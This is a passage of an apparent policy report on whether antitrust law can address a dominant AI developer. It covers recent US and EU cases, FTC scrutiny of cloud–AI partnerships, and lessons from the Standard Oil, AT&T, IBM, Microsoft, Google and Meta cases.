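The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, is looking into Microsoft's practices. Sophia reports in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals* that the agency has asked competitors about Microsoft's bundling of AI, security and identity software.

Google has won two cases over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued in 2025. They argued that Google made publishers supply material for the summaries as a condition of appearing in search results, and then kept readers who would otherwise have visited the publishers' sites. Penske said its revenue from links to products had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024.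 On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", as quoted in The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*.

The publishers lost even though Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. They had argued, among other things, that Google traded search traffic for their content on unfair terms, but Mehta found no such trade. Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* quotes his view that publishers let Google copy their pages because it serves "their own independent interest in search traffic".

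Search Engine Journal reports why the judge rejected the other antitrust claims. The tying claim failed because Penske had not plausibly shown that search and AI Overviews are separate products. The publishers lacked standing to claim that Google was protecting its search monopoly, because they had not suffered the kind of injury the law requires. The attempted monopolisation claim failed because they had not properly defined the publishing markets that Google was supposedly about to take over, and Penske had not estimated Google's share of online publishing.

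Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to the publishers, but that it was up to lawmakers to deal with the economic harm innovation causes. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that he had dismissed similar claims from two local news publishers in March, partly because they did not take part in the search market. The order in Penske's case is final and can be appealed. The rulings don't make AI Overviews lawful in every respect, but they suggest that people who lose income to AI will struggle to use antitrust law if they are neither competitors nor customers in the market the company dominates.

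### Prices below cost

The developer could also try to drive out rivals by selling at a loss. Under *Brooke Group* (1993), a plaintiff must prove that the developer's prices are below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the developer is likely to recover the losses later through higher prices. Most courts compare the price with the cost of producing additional units and leave out fixed costs.

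A predatory pricing case against an AI developer would depend largely on how the court treats training costs. Suppose a developer spends $2 to process a million tokens, or $5 including a share of its training costs. If it charges $3, it loses money overall but covers its running costs, and most American courts would find no violation. A plaintiff could answer that training is a recurring expense because a developer has to keep training new models to stay in business. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer could raise prices later without drawing rivals back into the market, which is hard to predict when anyone can download a slightly older model.

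Buying up chips to keep them from rivals raises a similar problem. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007) the Supreme Court applied nearly the same test to companies that bid up the price of inputs. A plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much that it sold its own product at a loss, and that it was likely to recover that loss later. A developer that uses the chips to train successful models would have a good defence.

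### Abuse of dominance in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. It applies to more companies than Section 2, since the EU's Court of Justice normally presumes dominance at a market share of 50%. Our hypothetical developer would therefore probably remain dominant even if the market included open-weight models. The Court also holds that a dominant company has a special responsibility not to impair competition. But dominance itself is legal, and so is driving out less efficient rivals by offering something better.

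The developer's growth would therefore not break Article 102, but its later conduct would face closer scrutiny than in the United States. A dominant company can break EU law by charging customers unfairly high prices, which *Trinko* allows in the United States. Selling at a loss is also riskier in the EU. The $3 price in the example above could be illegal if the European Commission proved it was part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Commission would not have to show that the developer could recover its losses.

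Article 102 also lists "limiting production, markets or technical development" to consumers' disadvantage as an abuse. A lawyer might argue that a developer does this when it keeps its best model to itself. But the Court has been cautious about forcing companies to share. In *Bronner* (1998) it required, among other things, that the product be indispensable to the rival and that the refusal to supply it be likely to eliminate the rival's competition.

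In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the *Bronner* test, under which a dominant company's refusal to give competitors access to a facility is an abuse only if the facility is indispensable to them. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with the system. The Court held that a refusal can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, provided the company built it for others to use as well as itself. By that reasoning, a developer that lets outside companies build on its models could have to treat competitors' applications more fairly. *Bronner* would probably still apply to a model built only for the developer's own researchers.

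EU law is narrower than US law in one respect. Section 2 covers attempts to monopolise, whereas Article 102 applies only to a company that is already dominant. Article 102 would not cover a developer with a 30% share and a rapidly growing private lead.

### Merger law

Merger law is stricter, because it requires neither monopoly power nor misconduct. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire shares or assets if the acquisition may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The government has to show only a reasonable probability of harm.

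Enforcers measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. In a market with shares of 75, 15, 9 and 1%, the index is 5,625 + 225 + 81 + 1 = 5,932. If the leading developer buys the smallest, the index rises by 2 × 75 × 1, or 150 points. Under their 2023 guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut that presumption. The leading developer could lawfully take the whole market by making better models, but the agencies would presume it illegal for that developer to buy a rival with a 1% share.

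Merger law lets the government act early, because companies must report most large acquisitions in advance and usually wait 30 days before completing them. But a developer that grows without buying other companies never has to file these reports. Companies can also gain influence over one another without an ordinary takeover, by making investments, signing long-term contracts or hiring staff.

### What the FTC found in the cloud partnerships

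In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. It cites press reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. This matters for merger control because the duty to report a share purchase in advance generally applies to voting shares.

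The partnerships nonetheless gave the cloud companies considerable influence. Depending on the deal, they received a share of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which the FTC's staff called circular spending. In return, the developers got cheaper computing power, while their investors gained access to technical and financial information unavailable to other companies. At least one investor could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The companies also discussed, in some internal documents, the possibility that a cloud company would eventually buy its partner.

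The staff identified three possible harms. Cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power was scarce, developers might find it hard to switch suppliers, and investors might use what they learned to compete with the companies they funded. The staff had some evidence that computing power was already short. One cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed graphics chips for short periods. But the staff did not establish that the partnerships had caused the shortage or assess whether any company had broken the law.

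In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported releasing the staff's findings but, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, objected to the part on possible harms, cautious as it was. President Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman that same month.

The study did not lead directly to any enforcement, but the FTC opened a separate investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 and continued it under Ferguson. In late 2024 it demanded records on Microsoft's AI business going back to 2016. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* reports that one concern was whether Microsoft had dropped competing projects of its own because of its investment in OpenAI. By February 2026 the agency had sent formal demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors. More details emerged in June about its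 interest in Microsoft's licensing terms and the AI features in Microsoft's office software (Kim, 2026, *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*). The FTC has not publicly accused Microsoft of breaking the law over its partnership with OpenAI.

### Hiring a rival's staff

Microsoft absorbed much of its rival Inflection in 2024 by hiring its staff and licensing its technology, without buying any of its shares. The FTC began examining whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid the reporting rules, which then applied to acquisitions worth more than about $119 million, according to The Daily Upside's *AI Enters its Antitrust Era*. The agency has not publicly challenged the deal.

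The FTC would have a plausible argument if it challenged Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and an agency can challenge a deal that nobody had to report. Britain's competition authority accepted a similar argument under British law in September 2024, when it decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger. It then cleared the merger because Inflection had been only a weak competitor. Microsoft could reply that employees are free to change jobs and that Inflection continued to exist.

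Other large companies made similar deals that year. The FTC's staff noted that in June Adept's chief executive went to run one of Amazon's AI units, and in August Character.AI's chief executive became one of three people leading work on Google's Gemini models. Such deals are also hard to undo. A court can cancel a licence or order a company to sell a business, but it can't make researchers return to their old employer or forget what they have learned since.

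## What did earlier cases against technology monopolies achieve?

When a court finds that a company has broken antitrust law, it can ban certain practices, make the company license its technology, or order a divestiture, which forces the company to sell or separate part of its business. Often the two sides agree on terms in a consent decree, a settlement that the court enforces as its own order.

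Most arguments about how to treat today's technology companies draw on five federal cases under the Sherman Act.

| Company | Suit filed | End of the case | Time taken | What the government wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4½ years | Dissolution of the parent company | Break-up into 34 companies |
| AT&T | January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 years | Separation of its equipment maker | Free licences to existing patents; AT&T confined to telecommunications |
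| IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 | 13 years | Break-up | The government dropped the case |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7 years, and 2 more until the break-up took effect | Separation of equipment making, and of long-distance from local service | Separation of local phone service into seven companies in January 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2001 | 3½ years, and 1 more for court approval | At first a ban on certain practices, later a break-up | Rules on the treatment of PC makers and the disclosure of technical information |

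### Standard Oil

Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil by the 1880s. It kept this position by controlling transport, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). It owned pipelines and had contracts with the railways that shut out competitors, so other refiners struggled to get their oil to customers. The court divided the company into so many smaller ones that no successor would control the pipelines or buy enough rail transport to impose such contracts again.

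The break-up became the model for later ones, but splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies changed less at first than one might expect. Standard Oil's shareholders received a proportionate stake in every successor, so the same people owned all the new companies. John D. Rockefeller, who held about a quarter of the shares, grew richer as their price rose. Competition had also begun before the ruling, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere helped to cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds.

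### How AT&T kept its factories in 1956

AT&T headed a group of companies known as the Bell System. In the mid-1950s it controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local phone companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which as a result made more than 90% of American telecommunications equipment. Western Electric's designs came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor in 1947.

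The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the equipment market by signing exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies, and to buy equipment through competitive bidding.

The Defense Department opposed separating Western Electric from AT&T. Western Electric made anti-aircraft missiles and ran Sandia, a laboratory that engineered nuclear weapons. In July 1953 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, wrote to the Attorney General that the separation would harm national defence. A House subcommittee that later investigated the settlement found that AT&T had supplied much of the letter's text.

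The Justice Department also had reason to settle, because Stanley Barnes, the new head of its Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to clear them quickly. According to the website History of Computer Communications, his staff suggested in private meetings with AT&T that it could keep Western Electric in return for a face-saving concession. Another reason for AT&T to prefer a consent decree was that losing in court would have exposed it to triple damages in private lawsuits.

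The decree of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of any business other than telecommunications. Those patents made up 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported at the time that companies using the free patents had to license their own to AT&T for a reasonable fee. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) attributes the lack of a break-up to the Defense Department's lobbying.

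A settlement like this would now face more public scrutiny. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) describes the Tunney Act of 1974, which Congress passed partly to protect antitrust settlements from politics. The act requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed decree and take comments for 60 days, after which a federal judge must decide whether the decree is in the public interest. The act does not cover a decision to drop a case.

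### What the free patents did

The 1956 decree is a good test of compulsory licensing because it changed who could use Bell's inventions but did not break up the company. Watzinger and colleagues measured its effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since a patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. In the later journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with exactly matched patents owned by others, to account for anything that affected both groups.

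In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, according to the 2017 version. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, old companies by only about 6%. The additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion, by a rough calculation. Over five years, the total number of patents grew by 25% more in fields with freed Bell patents than in similar fields without them.

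The study found that follow-on innovation rose only outside telecommunications. About 58% of Bell's patents had their main use in other industries, partly because of the company's military research during the Second World War. The study found no such increase in the telephone equipment market, which the government had sued to open.

VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains that a start-up could now use Bell's patents to build a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to. Bell's local companies were the main customers for equipment, and they refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. A company that put transistors into hearing aids or computers did not need Bell's permission to sell them. Free licences therefore helped inventors only where they could also reach customers. The same limit would apply if a court made a dominant AI developer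 license its models while the developer's own phones or cloud remained the only way to reach most users.

The explanation is convincing, but besides freeing the patents, the decree kept Bell out of every other industry. Young electronics companies no longer had to fear that Bell, with its leading industrial laboratory, would enter their markets. Some of the 17% may come from that protection, which also applied only outside telecommunications.

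The most popular claim about the decree is that it created Silicon Valley. Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, said in September 2025 that it had planted the seeds, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025). Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who credited the 1949 lawsuit and the liberal licensing that followed it with letting the commercial chip industry get started.

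Moore's version fits the dates better. Bell Labs began licensing the transistor widely in 1952, four years before the decree, and William Shockley, one of its inventors, was already setting up his own company in California when the two sides settled. AT&T had good reason to license generously while the government was suing it over its patents, and also because the armed forces wanted many suppliers of transistors. The decree then removed the royalties. The case probably helped the chip industry grow faster, although part of that help came from the pending suit rather than the decree, and the growth had other causes too.

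AT&T lost less from the licences than most companies would, because regulators already limited its profits on phone service and it could charge reasonable fees for patents it obtained later. Bell's own follow-on innovation fell somewhat, but much less than other companies' rose, and its researchers concentrated more on telecommunications. An AI developer that expected to give away every future model would have a stronger reason to cut its research.

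### IBM and the software industry

IBM signed a consent decree in January 1956, when its main business was machines that processed punched cards. It had only rented these machines out, but the decree required it to offer them for sale as well. By the late 1960s, IBM had about 70% of the market for general-purpose computers.

The Justice Department sued IBM again in January 1969, on the last working day of President Johnson's term. It accused IBM of charging a single price for computers, software and support, of cutting prices selectively where it faced competition, and of announcing new machines early so that customers would not buy a competitor's. The trial did not begin until 1975, and it took about 700 days in court and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982 William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, dropped the case as "without merit". IBM had launched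 its personal computer five months earlier, and the computer industry had grown beyond the market at issue in the case.

IBM nevertheless made one important change. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, it announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and support. Customers had been getting this software with the machine at no extra charge, which made it hard for independent companies to sell them competing programs. Once IBM's programs had prices, those companies could undercut them.

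The main evidence that the lawsuit caused IBM's pricing change is the timing and the testimony of insiders. Watts Humphrey, an IBM executive who worked on the change, later wrote that the company's lawyers had warned that its single price could be illegal tying. The Justice Department had been investigating IBM for about two years before it sued, so the pressure began before the lawsuit.

There is also evidence against crediting the government's lawsuit with IBM's pricing change and the growth of the software industry. IBM told customers in December 1968, before the government filed, that it was planning to change how it charged them. Software was becoming expensive to write, which gave IBM a commercial reason to charge for it. Some independent companies were already selling programs. Applied Data Research had offered one that drew flowcharts since the mid-1960s, and it brought its own antitrust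 suit against IBM in 1969. The industry also benefited from IBM's System/360, a family of computers introduced in 1964. These computers could run the same programs, so a software company could write a program once and sell it to thousands of customers.

Fear of antitrust liability probably made IBM charge separately for software and services earlier and more fully than it otherwise would have. The government's case was one source of that fear, along with private suits. But IBM made the decision within the first five months of the case, so the rest of the thirteen years of litigation can't explain it. The independent software industry would probably have grown anyway, though more slowly.

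The long trial may also have made IBM cautious about crushing smaller companies, as Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues. When IBM built its personal computer, it bought the operating system from Microsoft on terms that let Microsoft sell it to other manufacturers. Those terms created an open market for IBM-compatible computers and made Microsoft the next monopolist. A simpler explanation for the terms is that IBM wanted the machine ready within about a year and did not expect the operating system to matter so much. Both explanations could be true, and IBM's records of the deal don't settle the question.

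### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T's critics were right that the 1956 decree would not open the telephone market. When the Justice Department sued again in 1974, it complained that AT&T's local companies still bought most of their equipment from Western Electric. The local companies had also refused to connect other makers' equipment or to pass calls to competing long-distance companies. AT&T was then the country's largest private employer, with a million workers, and its revenue equaled 1.7% of national output, compared with 1.3% for Apple in 2020.

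The Defense Department again wanted the case to end, and so did much of the Reagan administration. Baxter held out and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulating the price of local calls gave AT&T a reason to seek monopoly profits in neighboring, less regulated markets. His success fits a trend. O'Keefe surveyed twelve cases in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI* and found that economic arguments had gained weight relative to national security over the past century.

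In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up all its local phone companies. They became seven regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells. These had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not make equipment. AT&T kept Western Electric, its long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. It was also freed from the 1956 ban on entering the computer business, which may be one reason it agreed.

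The local companies were now free to buy equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the break-up also led to more inventions. They sorted American inventors' patents into the narrow technology groups that patent offices use. A group counted as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. This gave them 232 telecommunications groups, which they compared with 6,144 other groups in the same 75 broader fields. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the break-up as

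(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T is the number of patents filed per year in the telecommunications groups and C is the number in the comparison groups. The subscript 1 stands for 1981, the last year before the announcement, and 2 for the average of 1982 to 1990. Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that affected all inventors alike.

By this measure, patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7 to 31%). That is about 14 more patents a year in each of the 75 fields, or 1,065 a year in total, which is 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63% of the increase, and newcomers for the rest. Inventions also became more varied, as the number of narrow subgroups with at least one new patent rose by 7%. This suggests that Bell had been trying fewer approaches than would have been best for the country.

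Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs, whose research has won nine Nobel Prizes. Four of those prizes were for work done between 1982 and 1990. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how much Bell would have patented without the break-up by combining data from other large companies whose earlier patenting had followed a similar path. Bell's successors filed 107 (24%) fewer patents a year than this estimate, but about 16 (37%) more of the patents that later inventors cited most.

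The 24% figure is less certain than it looks. IBM makes up 49% of the stand-in, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. If the end of that case encouraged IBM to patent more, Bell's decline would look larger than it was. The result for highly cited patents is less exposed to this problem because IBM makes up only 6.5% of the stand-in used there. The study ends in 1990, so it doesn't cover the following decades, when Bell Labs shrank drastically.

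Bell also withheld an invention from its customers. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded. Watzinger and Schnitzer connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces sales the monopolist already has. An AI developer has a different motive for withholding a model, since it can use the model to build a better one, but its customers also can't ask for a product they don't know exists.

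### Did the break-up cause the inventions?

Watzinger and Schnitzer looked at research spending because companies might have started filing more patents without inventing more, especially after Congress created a special appeals court for patents in 1982. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System increased this spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, while there was no such jump in comparable industries. Watzinger and Schnitzer also removed patents on software and data transmission, where the rules had just changed, and still found a 16% increase in the remaining patents.

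New technology could also have caused the rise in patenting, and this explanation is harder to exclude. Commercial mobile phone service began in the United States in 1983, and optical fibre and digital switches were spreading at about the same time. A boom in these technologies would have raised patenting in telecommunications but not in other fields, which is what the study found. Comparing telecommunications with other fields therefore can't separate the effect of such a boom from that of the break-up.

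The break-up is the more likely main cause for two reasons. Patenting in the two sets of groups followed the same path from 1970 until the announcement, then diverged right after it. The local companies also started buying from outsiders, which gave those outsiders a new reason to invent. Still, part of the 19% may be due to the new technologies.

Watzinger and Schnitzer cite the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil as further support. Patents in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% after the break-up compared with similar fields, with a confidence interval of 5 to 25%. They argue that two unrelated coincidences more than 70 years apart would be surprising. The oil result is weaker. Old records rarely name a patent's owner, so the study counted a field as oil-related if a 1930s patent in that field had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method may favour fields that the oil industry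 entered after the break-up. Cars also became common in the years after 1911, and demand for petrol would have encouraged oil inventions even if Standard Oil had stayed whole.

The break-up also had drawbacks. American companies lost market share to foreign ones. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 its imports exceeded its exports by $2.6 billion. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) advises using break-ups only when their benefits are large and no less harmful measure would achieve them. AT&T met the second condition better than most companies, since it had already been through decades of regulation and one consent decree.

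The separation did not last either. Congress replaced the decree with a new telecommunications law in 1996, and the regional companies began to merge. By the end of 2006, four of the seven belonged to a single company, which had also bought what was left of AT&T and taken its name. Mobile phones and cable had given customers other choices by then, so the reunited company had less power over them than the old AT&T had.

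### Microsoft, Google and the web

In the late 1990s, more than 90% of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows because most programs were written for it, and programmers wrote for Windows because most customers had it. Netscape's web browser threatened Microsoft's dominance because if programs could run inside a browser, customers would care less about which operating system they used.

Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and built it into Windows. It forbade PC makers to remove the browser and signed contracts under which internet providers promoted it instead of Netscape. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998. After a trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and ordered it to split into one company for Windows and another for everything else.

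An appeals court unanimously upheld the central finding in June 2001 but cancelled the break-up, because Jackson had not held a proper hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. The judges also worried about the delay, remarking that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The Bush administration then stopped seeking a break-up. O'Keefe notes that after the attacks of 11 September a new judge told the two sides to settle faster.

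Under the settlement, Microsoft could not punish PC makers for promoting competitors' software and had to let them hide Internet Explorer. It also had to give other companies the technical information needed to make their programs work well with Windows. The court supervised parts of the agreement until 2011. The settlement came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. Most people were already using Internet Explorer when the settlement was reached, and Windows kept its share of personal computers for years.

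Supporters of the case against Microsoft say that its main beneficiary was Google, which was founded four months after the government sued. Most people reached Google through Internet Explorer, on a computer running Windows. Microsoft could have sent their searches to its own service or made Google's pages load badly, but either would have been dangerous while a court was watching. The settlement also gave Google a way to complain. When Google objected in 2007 that Windows Vista put rival programs for searching a computer's files at a disadvantage, Microsoft agreed to change it.

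The opposite view is that the web had already made Microsoft's methods ineffective. Google's service ran on its own computers and worked in any browser, so Google needed no technical information from Microsoft and no agreement with a PC maker. It was handling about 100 million searches a day by 2001, before the settlement. Microsoft made its own search service the default in Internet Explorer, but people went to Google anyway because its results were better. Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology until 2005, which suggests that it underestimated search more than it feared the courts.

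The web explains better than the Microsoft case why Google could exist and attract users. At most, the case kept Microsoft from using its control of the browser to stop Google. Nobody can know whether Microsoft would have done so without the case, but its treatment of Netscape makes the worry reasonable. If the case did help Google succeed, then, as with the IBM case, a competitor that benefited became a monopolist itself.

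### What these companies had that an AI developer may lack

Standard Oil's pipelines and AT&T's phone lines were physical networks that took decades to build and stayed useful for decades, so even a late remedy could address the source of each company's power. The wire into a customer's house was as important to AT&T in 1984 as it had been in 1949. IBM and Microsoft had no comparable network, but their customers' programs depended on their systems and would have been expensive to rewrite.

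An AI model loses its value much sooner. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones after about four months. If the government sued over today's models and the case lasted as long as either AT&T case, the court would be dividing up or licensing products that customers had abandoned years before. An AI developer's computing power, staff and customer relationships last longer.

Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether the Bell break-up can serve as a model for current cases. They would first ask whether the company uses its control of something essential to exclude competitors from a related market, and whether those competitors are ready to enter. The AI industry easily meets the second condition, since several developers are close behind the leader. Whether a company meets the first depends on what it controls. A court could separate Google's cloud business or Android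 from its AI laboratory, much as the 1982 decree separated local telephone lines from equipment making. A developer that rents its computing power and sells through other companies' stores has nothing similar to separate.

Compulsory licensing would also work differently for AI developers, which keep many of their training methods confidential as trade secrets. A patent describes the invention in public, so in 1956 the government only had to make AT&T stop charging for licenses. A court would have to order an AI developer to reveal its methods and then check that it had left nothing out. This can be slow. Under its settlement, Microsoft took so long to produce usable documents on how its systems communicated that the court extended that part of the agreement by two years.

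An AI developer would be easier to divide than a phone company in one respect, because a court could give each successor a complete copy of a model at almost no cost, whereas a telephone line can go to only one of them. The successors would still have to divide the data centres, and researchers could join either company or leave both.

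## Can a court case keep pace with a fast-growing AI company?

The US government's search case against Google is the best recent guide to how long a monopolisation case takes, and AI changed the market during the case. The Justice Department and 11 states sued on 20 October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They accused Google of protecting its search monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021.

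The two sides spent almost three years preparing for trial, which began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks (Department of Justice, 2025). Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act. He held a second trial, on remedies, in spring 2025 and announced his decision on 2 September. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) explains that the two sides disagreed about what the decision meant, so Mehta did not issue a final judgment until 5 December. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, more than five years after the complaint.

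### What the court ordered and refused

For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser and some other products. It must also give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. To qualify, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a company must protect the data, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising. Competitors can also license Google's search results. The government wanted generous terms, but FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert Judge's Remedies Decision in Google Search* reports that Google only has to offer ordinary commercial ones.

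Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He also rejected a plan that could have forced Google to sell the Android operating system later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* quotes his explanation that Google had not used either product to impose its illegal restraints. He let Google keep paying to be the default, partly because Apple and other partners would lose money under a ban. He offered to reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies fail to restore competition.

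Generative AI was a major reason for this caution. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. At the 2023 trial, chatbots had seemed a distant threat to Google. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that answered questions people used to type into a search engine. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. He still found that Google dominated search, so he was relying on a forecast that the new competition would continue.

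### How the order reaches Gemini

Google's chatbot, Gemini, did not exist when the government sued and played no part in the violation. Mehta nevertheless included the Gemini app in the ban on exclusive contracts, because Google could otherwise use the same methods to win the next market. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store or receive payments for Search. It also can't forbid them to offer competing chatbots, though it can pay them to feature Gemini for up to a year at a time.

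Google had already started paying Samsung to install Gemini on phones. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the payments had begun in January, five months after Mehta ruled that Google's search contracts were illegal.

The order does not affect how Google trains Gemini, how much computing power it uses or whether it builds Gemini into its own products. It extends a remedy for search to Gemini because Google could distribute both through the same contracts. A developer that gained its lead inside its own laboratory would have no such contracts for a court to ban.

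AI companies may also benefit from the data Google has to share. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that Google had refused in 2024 to sell OpenAI access to its search results. He said OpenAI was still years away from being able to use its own technology to answer most questions that need a web search.

### The appeals

Google appealed both the finding and the remedies. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google had not yet been required to hand over any data in May 2026. A committee Mehta set up to supervise the process had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for recipients.

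In its appeal, Google argues that Apple and others chose its search engine because it was the best. It also wants generative AI companies excluded from the data sharing because their products did not exist in the period the case covers. But competition from these companies was a major reason Mehta refused the harsher remedies. If Google wins this point and the rest of the judgment stands, competition from AI companies will have helped it avoid a break-up, but those companies will get none of the data.

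In the Google search case, the Justice Department and the states have asked the appeals court to consider a payment ban (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Both sides want a quick hearing and have jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). By then the case would be more than six years old, and the losing side could still go to the Supreme Court.

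### Meta's market changed before the ruling

In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, arguing that it had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency defined the market as personal social networking, meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. That market included only Meta's apps, Snapchat and a tiny service called MeWe.

The FTC had to rewrite its complaint after a judge dismissed the first version, and the trial did not begin until spring 2025. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC had to prove Meta still held a monopoly, whatever power it had when it bought the two companies. This requirement comes from the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek an injunction against a company that is violating or about to violate the law.

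By then, Meta's apps mainly showed people short videos made by strangers and chosen by AI. Boasberg found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. TikTok and YouTube offered much the same videos, so he included them in the market, which made Meta's share too small for a monopoly. In a passage quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, he accepted that the FTC's narrower market might have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

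A faster court might have given the FTC a better chance, but the court caused only part of the delay. The agency reviewed and allowed both purchases when Meta made them, then waited more than six years after the WhatsApp deal to sue.

A case against an AI developer could fail in the same way. The government might sue over a market for frontier models and find at trial that customers now buy complete software agents from different companies. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman Act, which is worded differently from the FTC Act, but a judge would still hesitate to impose a remedy on a market that no longer exists.

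### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

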